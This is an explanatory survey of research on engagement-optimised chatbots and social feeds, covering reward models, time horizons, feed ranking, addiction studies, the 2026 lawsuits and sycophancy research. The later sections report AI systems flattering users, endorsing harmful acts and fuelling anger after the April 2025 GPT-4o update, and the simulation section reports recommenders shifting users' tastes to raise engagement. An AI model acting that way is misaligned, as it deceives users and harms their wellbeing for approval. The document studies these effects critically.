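*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in optimising for engagement on Chai, a commercial app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers assumed that users who found the replies captivating would talk for longer and come back more often.

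The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model trained on past conversations chose which one to send. The chatbot itself wasn't trained on engagement. The researchers tested three reward models, each on a separate group of new users for thirty days, and compared the results with those of a group whose chatbot had no reward model. The first reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether she would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and the third whether she would do both.

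| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The model optimised only for longer conversations produced the longest ones but the smallest gain in retention. The model optimised to avoid rejected replies hardly lengthened conversations but increased retention about twice as much. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the size of that gap is uncertain. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern with another chatbot, Zo, where users who had very long sessions had fewer of them. This is only a correlation, but it is another reason not to treat engagement as a single quantity. A company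 that optimises session length may get a different product from one that optimises return visits.

Irvine and colleagues raised retention by almost a third with very little optimisation pressure, since their reward model only chose among four replies. It is much less clear whether this was bad for users. They didn't measure loneliness, wellbeing or control over use, and the chatbot may simply have become more enjoyable to talk to.

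Another of their experiments somewhat supports this more innocent explanation. They trained reward models on users' ratings of one to four stars. Models trained to target at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by about 9% and 10% respectively, while one trained to target four stars had no clear effect. This suggests that filtering out bad replies mattered more than finding irresistible ones.

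The paper also looks unfinished, with placeholders where some numbers should be. Its abstract says conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest increase in its results is 54%, part of which came from using a different chatbot.

### The time-horizon problem

A system's horizon is how far ahead its training counts rewards. A chatbot that learns from a thumbs-up on each reply has a horizon of one step, while one that learns from whether the user is still active next year has a very long horizon.

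A system that optimises over a short horizon doesn't account for delayed harm. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes readers trust the site less, so a system that counts only today's clicks will keep choosing such headlines, while one that also counts next month's can learn to stop. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

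Short horizons can also miss benefits. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give a simple model in which watch time equals the quality of a video multiplied by the viewer's attention span:

Watch time = quality × attention span

Next attention span = 0.5 × current attention span + quality

If quality stays at 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then doubles, watch time immediately doubles to 4. But better videos also increase the viewer's attention span, so watch time keeps rising towards 8. A one-day test would therefore detect only a third of the eventual gain.

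However, longer horizons also give a system more ways to change the user. A system that counts rewards over only five steps can't learn to make a change that takes twenty. And if a change lowers the reward at first, as Bob's did, it raises the total only when enough later steps count. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users. They construct cases in which influencing the user raises the total reward over a medium horizon but not over a short or a long one.

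A longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. Clickbait eventually lowers it because disappointed readers leave, but a dependent user stays, as the woman with the companion app did even when it left her worse off. If a system is rewarded for her visits, that harm doesn't lower its reward over a day or over ten years. A longer horizon can even increase the reward for harms that keep people coming back.

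### A simulation of shifting preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated how optimising a recommender over a long horizon affects simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and it tended to move towards whatever the user expected to see. Users whose tastes were near two of the directions chose less randomly, so the system could predict their choices better and get more engagement from them.

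The researchers compared a system that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised long-term engagement. They scored the items users chose by the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
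| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes developed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-run system achieved 31% more engagement by concentrating users' tastes in one small region of the circle. The items were worth nothing to users when judged by their original tastes. The immediate-engagement system pushed users the same way, but less strongly. When the researchers also penalised the long-run system for changing users' tastes, its engagement fell to 5.28 and its score judged by their original tastes rose to 6.21.

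The researchers deliberately chose a setup in which the long-run system would act on its incentive, and they say the same won't be true of every real setting. They also noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how often recommender systems cause harmful changes in preferences in practice. The simulation is therefore evidence that the incentive can lead a system to change its users' preferences, but not that any real feed has done so.

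### Which preferences should count

Judging a system by users' original preferences does not always protect them, because those preferences can be part of the problem. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Likewise, if a user starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves his original preferences will keep him one, and will try to convert him again if he changes his mind. If a user is already dependent on a system when the company collects her feedback, the system could keep encouraging her dependence.

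The paper compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count. All of them either reward some undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. One of the more cautious rules allows a system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as happy with the result as if the system had done nothing. This rule makes the system leave Bob alone, which seems right, but it also stops the personal trainer from getting Diana off her sofa.

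### Whether current training is strong enough

Today's training methods may be too weak to exploit these incentives. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two. Training became unstable, and they concluded that their method wasn't good enough at optimising over several steps.

It is also hard for a system to learn how to cause lasting changes in users, because the evidence is sparse. Someone who is still using a chatbot after thirty days may have read a thousand of its replies, and her return doesn't show which of them mattered. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots trained by 2024 had learned elaborate, months-long strategies for creating dependence, though methods for training models on long tasks have improved since then. The reason applies less to flattery and harmful encouragement,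 which Williams and colleagues' models learned within a few rounds using short horizons.

A company can also optimise over a long horizon even if its training software doesn't. Chai's reward models were based only on how users responded over the next few messages, but Irvine and colleagues compared the models by how many users were still active a month later. If a company repeatedly runs such comparisons and keeps the winner each time, it selects for whatever keeps people active for a month, including dependence. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system really optimises only over a short horizon. An auditor who read only the training code could find a horizon of a few messages and miss the selection for month-long retention.

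## Feeds optimised for engagement

Chai's developers judged their chatbots partly by how many users were still active a month later. Social media companies had long chosen between versions of their feeds in a similar way. Researchers have better evidence about feeds than about companion apps, because they have paid thousands of people to stop using a platform and asked others to rate the posts its algorithm chose for them.

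### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a feed, a recommender system gathers posts she might see, predicts how she would react to each one, and combines the predictions into a score:

Score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight the company gives that reaction. Posts with the highest scores appear first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long a user would watch each video and whether they would like it or comment.

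When a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, the weight it gives each kind of response can matter as much as the predictions. In 2018 Facebook adopted a scheme that gave a like 1 point, a reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30, according to leaked documents reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2021. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a substantial comment on it. The photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If she has a 5% chance of liking a political argument and a 4% chance of writing a substantial comment on it, the argument scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25 and appears above the photo. If a substantial comment earned 5 points instead of 30, both posts would score 0.25.

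Software learns the predictions from past reactions, but people choose the weights, usually by testing different versions of the formula on users. A formula with no weight for time spent can therefore still maximise time spent, if the company picks the version that keeps users on the platform longest.

### How YouTube and Facebook changed their objectives

In 2012 YouTube stopped recommending videos mainly by expected clicks and began to favour watch time. In a 2016 paper, three Google engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, explained that ranking by clicks promoted misleading videos that people didn't finish, so their system scored each video by the watch time they expected from showing it. They also reported continually tuning the formula with live experiments.

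This fixed a real problem, but watch time also favours whatever keeps someone up until two in the morning. The old measure would have counted that viewing as only a few clicks.

Facebook took a different direction in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He said that research linked connecting with friends to wellbeing, while passively reading or watching might do less good. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and he accepted this because he considered time spent a poor guide to what was good for users.

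Facebook still had no way to measure whether an interaction was meaningful, so it replaced one proxy with another, counting comments, reshares and reactions using the points described above. The leaked documents show that Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage in news and politics, because angry posts attract long arguments. Publishers and political parties soon worked out which posts the new measure rewarded.

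### What users say about the posts an algorithm picks

Milli and colleagues tested whether people want the tweets that engagement ranking selects. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then went through all of these in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

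The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD is a medium one.

| Measure | Ranked tweets compared with recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 SD |
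| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that the extra time came with only slightly more approval of the tweets overall, and with less approval of political tweets. Engagement was therefore of some use as a proxy for what people preferred, but it selected for strong feelings, both pleasant and unpleasant. The researchers had expected ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that companies keep whatever brings users back and that good moods would do so. The ranked tweets did make people happier, but not less angry.

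Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents hardly fell. Choosing tweets by what people say they want may therefore give them a calmer feed with more of the views they already hold.

The study recorded people's reactions to about twenty tweets at one point in time. It supports the claim that a ranking system finds posts that raise engagement but aren't much more welcome to users than other posts. It can't show whether anyone found it harder to stop using the feed.

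### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment on loss of control. It defines addiction as the habit formation in Becker and Murphy's model combined with self-control problems, meaning that a person uses more today than she would have chosen in advance. This definition is looser than the clinical one because it doesn't require serious harm.

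In 2020 about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. That group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 39%. They still used them for 19 fewer minutes a day than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 fewer in the three weeks after that. The lasting gap suggests that past use affects present use.

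Participants had known about the bonus for three weeks before it started. Someone who took full account of her habit would have begun cutting down early, to make the paid period easier. Participants cut down early by only 12% of the amount the researchers' model predicts for such a person. Yet they accurately predicted how the bonus would affect their use after it ended. They apparently knew about the habit but didn't act on that knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's claim that addicts weigh the future effects of what they do.

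The researchers also randomly gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override it immediately. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. Average use in the group given the tool fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which a person with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

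Allcott and colleagues then used their model to estimate that, without self-control problems, participants would use the apps for 48 minutes a day less, or 31%. This is more than double the 22-minute reduction they observed, because in the model each cut in use weakens the habit, leading to further cuts. The 31% is less certain than the experimental results because it depends on the model's assumptions, such as habits fading at a constant rate. It also covers more than ranked feeds, because web browsers were among the six apps.

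Few participants were close to the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the study took place early in the pandemic. They also received guidance on setting limits during the surveys, so an app that only offered the option would probably have a smaller effect.

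The brief puts the cost of this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. That is well below the value of an individual platform to its users, for which the brief cites figures from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. On these figures, most people are better off with social media than without it, but would prefer to use it less. However, researchers often estimate a platform's value from how much people would have to be paid to give it up, which would count dependence as a benefit for someone like the woman with the companion app.

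### What happens when people leave

Several experiments have found that people feel slightly better when they cut down, which fits the idea that heavy use makes people worse off. The table gives the improvement in each experiment's overall measure of how people felt. The measures differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little.

| Change in use | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook for four weeks (study published in 2020) | 0.09 SD |
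| Cutting use by 56 minutes a day for a bonus | 0.09 SD |
| Getting the limit-setting tool | 0.04 SD, not significant |
| Leaving Facebook for five extra weeks (2025 study) | 0.06 SD |
| Leaving Instagram for five extra weeks (2025 study) | 0.04 SD, not significant after correction |

The bonus mostly improved concentration. It had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

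The largest of these studies, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers randomly chose 27% of them and offered each $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off for one week, so that both groups experienced leaving. Afterwards everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

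An improvement of 0.06 SD would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments improve people's emotional state by 0.27 SD on average, according to a review that the team cites. The Instagram result was statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they had tested.

These averages could understate the harm to dependent users. Only people willing to leave for $25 a week could take part, and someone who found it very hard to stop would presumably have asked for more. People who left Facebook spent most of the time they gained on other phone apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The experiment therefore compares Instagram with its rivals, some of which also rank posts by engagement, and it would find no difference if they were equally harmful. Leaving may also be less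 pleasant when all one's friends stay.

The study may also overstate the effect, because participants knew they had left the platform and many had probably read that social media was bad for them. An exploratory analysis found larger effects for Facebook users over 35 and for women aged 18 to 24 on Instagram. The Instagram result fits public concern about young women, but the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so another study would need to confirm them.

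### Ranking, autoplay, notifications and friends

Deleting an app removes all its features at once, so these experiments can't identify which one was responsible. In the position paper *Algorithmic Addiction by Design*, Nie (2025) blames several together: recommender systems choose absorbing posts, autoplay and infinite scroll remove the points where people would stop, and disappearing posts make people afraid of missing something. The argument is plausible, but Nie reports no experiments and doesn't estimate how much each feature contributes.

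Researchers have isolated the effects of ranking better than those of other feed features. Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that the same people got from a ranked feed and an unranked one on the same app. In a 2023 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their hostility towards political opponents didn't change significantly. Ranking increases use, but neither study tested whether it makes people lose control of their use.

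Some of the harm from social media doesn't depend on how posts are ranked. Students' mental health got worse when Facebook spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed, according to a 2022 study by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin. The study attributes this to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which they could do by looking at profiles.

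Autoplay and notifications probably act at different moments. Autoplay lengthens a session, as in the two-selves model, while a notification reaches someone who has already stopped, so it could increase the number of sessions without lengthening any of them. Separating these effects would require a trial that turned off one feature at a time for randomly chosen groups of users. Companies are well placed to run such a trial, and may already have, but they publish few results.

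People also return because their friends are there, which would be true even if the feed were chronological. Participants in the 2025 study could still use Messenger and WhatsApp, so they gave up the feed without losing all contact with their friends. The small improvement they reported therefore mostly reflects giving up the feed and the public side of the platform, and it provides little evidence about whether private messaging is good or bad for people.

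### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Allcott and colleagues conclude in their brief that many people are addicted to social media, citing both the experiment and what participants said before it. More than half thought they used their phones too much, and 41% often or always had at least one symptom that the researchers classed as severe. But 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Most felt that their phones made their lives better, while 19% felt that phones made their lives worse.

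In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood attribute most excessive social media use to habit rather than addiction. They surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram at least monthly. According to SocPortal's *Instagram users overestimate their "addiction" to the social network, study reveals*, 18% at least partly agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms suggesting that they might be. Anderson and Wood also found 4,383 American news articles that described social media use as an addiction and 50 that described it as a habit.

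The gap between 41% and 2% comes largely from how the researchers counted. One frequent symptom was enough to be included in the 41%, which also covers phone use in general, while the 2% had to show a pattern of symptoms. Neither figure is a good estimate of how common addiction is. The 41% would include someone who often loses sleep over her phone but has no other problem, and she isn't addicted by any clinical standard. The 2% is about eight people out of 380, so the true share could easily be 1% or 4%. The sample also had an average age of 44 and included people who opened Instagram only once or twice a month.

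Gunschera and colleagues (2026) point out that the widely used Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale takes its six components, such as tolerance and withdrawal, from substance addiction. Someone who often thinks about Instagram because she runs a shop on it could score highly without having a disorder. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that find widespread addiction. But if such scales don't measure addiction properly, low scores aren't strong evidence that it is rare either.

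Anderson and Wood's second study, of 824 users, suggests that calling Instagram use an addiction can itself be harmful. Users who framed their use this way felt less in control of it, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*, and blamed both themselves and the platform more, according to Nature Asia (2025). Some of the loss of control that people report in surveys may therefore come from hearing that they are addicts. This explanation fits the experimental results less well, since participants in *Digital Addiction* kept their limits for weeks and continued to use their phones less after the bonus ended.

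The two camps disagree less about behaviour than one would think from the headlines. Both think that habit explains much of people's use, and Allcott and colleagues add good evidence that many adults use these apps more than they want to. But clinicians require evidence of serious harm before they diagnose an addiction, and there is none for most of those adults, so "overuse" describes the average participant in these studies better than "addiction". "Addiction" may well be accurate for some of the 13% who lose more than 100 minutes a day, but nobody assessed them clinically. None of the experiments included anyone under 18, the group that parents and lawmakers worry about most.

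### What company documents show

In a 2019 paper, Facebook researchers estimated that 3.1% of American users had problematic use, meaning they felt that they lacked control over their use and that Facebook was harming their sleep, work or relationships. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, about one user in eight said that compulsive use affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. The company replied that problematic use isn't the same as addiction, which is true, but a product team would have reason to worry about either figure.

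According to court filings reported by Reuters in November 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, ran an internal study in 2020 called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and didn't publish the results, according to the filings. A spokesman said Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed.

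The study is weakened by lasting only a week and by its participants knowing what it was about, and the lawyers who quoted it were choosing documents to win a case. Its result is still in the same direction as those of the published experiments. Meta helped run the 2025 deactivation study and agreed that it couldn't block publication, so it didn't suppress all research of this kind.

These documents are better evidence of what Meta knew than of how much harm it caused. They show that its staff had reason to think some users were struggling to control their use and that taking a break might help. Whether Meta's conduct counts as what Critch and Russell call "willful indifference" depends on how far the company carried on as before, which is disputed and became a question for juries.

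### The 2026 trials

The first American lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a jury was *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.*, in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube at an early age because of how Meta and Google had designed them. On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million. Half was compensation and half punitive damages, according to *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, by Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents plaintiffs in these cases.

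Both companies said they disagreed with the verdict. Google planned to appeal and Meta was considering its options, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Google's spokesman argued that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

The companies first asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June. They had argued that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected them, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). That law generally shields online services from liability for what their users post, but Kuhl found that it didn't bar the plaintiff's case, which was about design and the companies' failure to warn her of the risks. If higher courts agree, the ruling will matter for thousands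 of similar lawsuits that are pending.

Jurors in a civil case decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, using evidence from witnesses the two sides chose, so their verdict isn't a scientific finding. These jurors were deciding about one woman, and they could be right that Instagram and YouTube harmed her even if most users come to no harm. Their award also doesn't show how much of the harm came from ranking, autoplay or anything else. Likewise, a verdict for the companies in another case wouldn't show that the apps are safe.

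News reports often mention a much larger verdict alongside this one, in which a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) explains that the state's attorney general had accused Meta of misleading users about the safety of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and of enabling child sexual exploitation. Neither accusation depends on anyone being addicted.

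## Chatbots optimised for approval

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot writes a new reply for each user. Its makers train it partly on how much people approve of its replies. Because people give this approval immediately, it can miss later effects, and many people like to hear that they are right.

### What a chatbot is rewarded for

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It first trains a model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then improves the model by reinforcement learning, with separate reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

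None of the signals on that list rewards the model for keeping people on ChatGPT, but how people use a new version can still affect which version OpenAI releases. Before a launch, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use.

Companies that sell companionship apps have a stronger reason to care about retention than those that sell general-purpose chatbots. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, argue that companion apps sell continuity, meaning access to a relationship that the user keeps only by paying. Replika and Kindroid, for example, charge for better memory and unlimited messages. A ChatGPT subscriber may only want help with spreadsheets, so any attachment she forms is a side effect of the product. Selling continuity gives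 companies a motive to encourage attachment, but we can't tell from their prices what they reward in training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

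The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest reply gets the higher total, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.68. Suppose engineers then have two new signals that each favour flattery as much as these ratings do. Each would look harmless when they tested it alone at 20%, but adding both would give the flattering reply the higher total.

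OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

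The company released the update because users had approved of it, despite the unease of some of its own testers, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller report of 2 May was more cautious, giving an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed. OpenAI didn't compare models trained with and without the thumbs-up data in either report, or say how much weight the data had, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from user ratings. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of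 a general effect.

The episode is good evidence that a chatbot can pass a test of user approval while getting worse in ways its makers consider serious. The small trial doesn't prove that users liked the flattery itself, because they compared whole models and may have preferred the new one for other reasons. OpenAI also published no evidence on whether the update harmed people or made them dependent, and a few days would have been too short to show much.

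### Do people prefer a chatbot that takes their side?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people react to sycophancy. They first measured how often eleven models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

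Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

The last two figures are less alarming than they look. The figure for harmful statements counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The typical model gave a clear verdict on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed only about one in ten of the full set. In the Reddit test, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have sided with the poster half the time. The test also included no posters who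 were in the right, so it can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement. The comparison with human advice is better evidence of flattery, although the human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists, and these may be blunter than advice from most people's friends.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chat in which the model was instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the results of the third experiment.

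| What participants reported | Supportive chatbot compared with critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies | +9% |
| Trust in its competence | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |

A company that trained on these ratings would make its chatbot more supportive, whether or not the support was deserved. Warning people that they are reading a machine's opinion may not help much. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, participants who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but its support changed their judgement just as much.

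The design probably exaggerates how much people like flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot that condemned them whatever they had done. Some of the 13% may reflect a dislike of unfair criticism. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to feel they didn't owe an apology.

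The paper's title says that sycophancy "promotes dependence", but the researchers measured whether people intended to use the chatbot again after a single conversation, without giving them the chance to do so. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the extra appeal of a relationship-seeking chatbot faded with use, so intentions stated on the first day may not last.

### How newer models score

Cheng and colleagues tested their eleven models between March and August 2025. OpenAI's own tests from that year suggest that its models were becoming less sycophantic. When it launched GPT-5 in August, it said that the model gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of a set of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. In October it reported that, in a set of difficult conversations where users showed signs of emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted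 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

OpenAI wrote these tests and defined what counted as a good answer, so the results are weaker evidence than an independent comparison. The 2025 scores from OpenAI and from Cheng and colleagues also do not apply to the leading models of 2026. The GPT-4o episode showed that a single update can change a model's behaviour within days.

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) points out that some emotional harm builds up over weeks or months, even though no individual message looks wrong. If a chatbot comforts a lonely man every evening for months, each reply may deserve a good score, but a test that grades one reply at a time can't show whether he has stopped calling his sister.

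### A month of assigned conversations

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Across the nine resulting groups, 981 people completed the study.

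People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. The researchers assigned the versions, so the design probably caused these differences, though speaking may simply take longer than typing.

The engaging voice didn't make people more dependent than text did. After allowing for time spent, people who used either voice ended up less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one on a five-point scale. They were also less lonely, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent. All of these differences are very small.

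An exploratory analysis suggests why text did worse. Empathetic messages made up 47% of the text version's replies, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. People also disclosed more about themselves when typing, perhaps because nobody could overhear them.

The researchers adjusted for time spent, which the voices had increased. If the engaging voice led people to talk for longer and this made some of them dependent, the adjustment would hide part of the harm. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any change in the first few days. About 61% of the 2,539 people who joined didn't finish. If those who disliked their version were more likely to leave, the groups were no longer fully comparable by the end.

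### Heavy users

Fang and colleagues set a minimum amount of use but let participants exceed it. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. At the end of the study, people who had spent longer were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, socialised less and showed more signs of problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores.

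This doesn't show that long conversations caused the loneliness, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. A man whose marriage broke up in the second week might talk to the chatbot more and end the month lonelier.

The trial offers weak evidence that design affects who becomes a heavy user. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most, the largest group was people given the engaging voice and a free choice of topic. But that tenth was only about 98 people, spread over nine groups.

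Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users by running automatic classifiers on more than three million conversations, without anyone reading them, to detect signs such as loneliness, affection or dependence on the chatbot. They focused on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, especially "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

Among about 6,000 power users, mostly English speakers, most people rarely or never triggered a typical classifier. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the share of a person's conversations that triggered the classifier mostly stayed level or fell, but it rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives caused the rise.

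On ChatGPT, where people choose between voice and text, most of the classifiers detected emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where researchers assigned people to one or the other, text conversations were more emotional. The difference on the platform therefore probably reflects who chooses voice and what they use it for.

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of its users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as did 0.03% of messages. The estimate was meant to capture people whose attachment seemed to come at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

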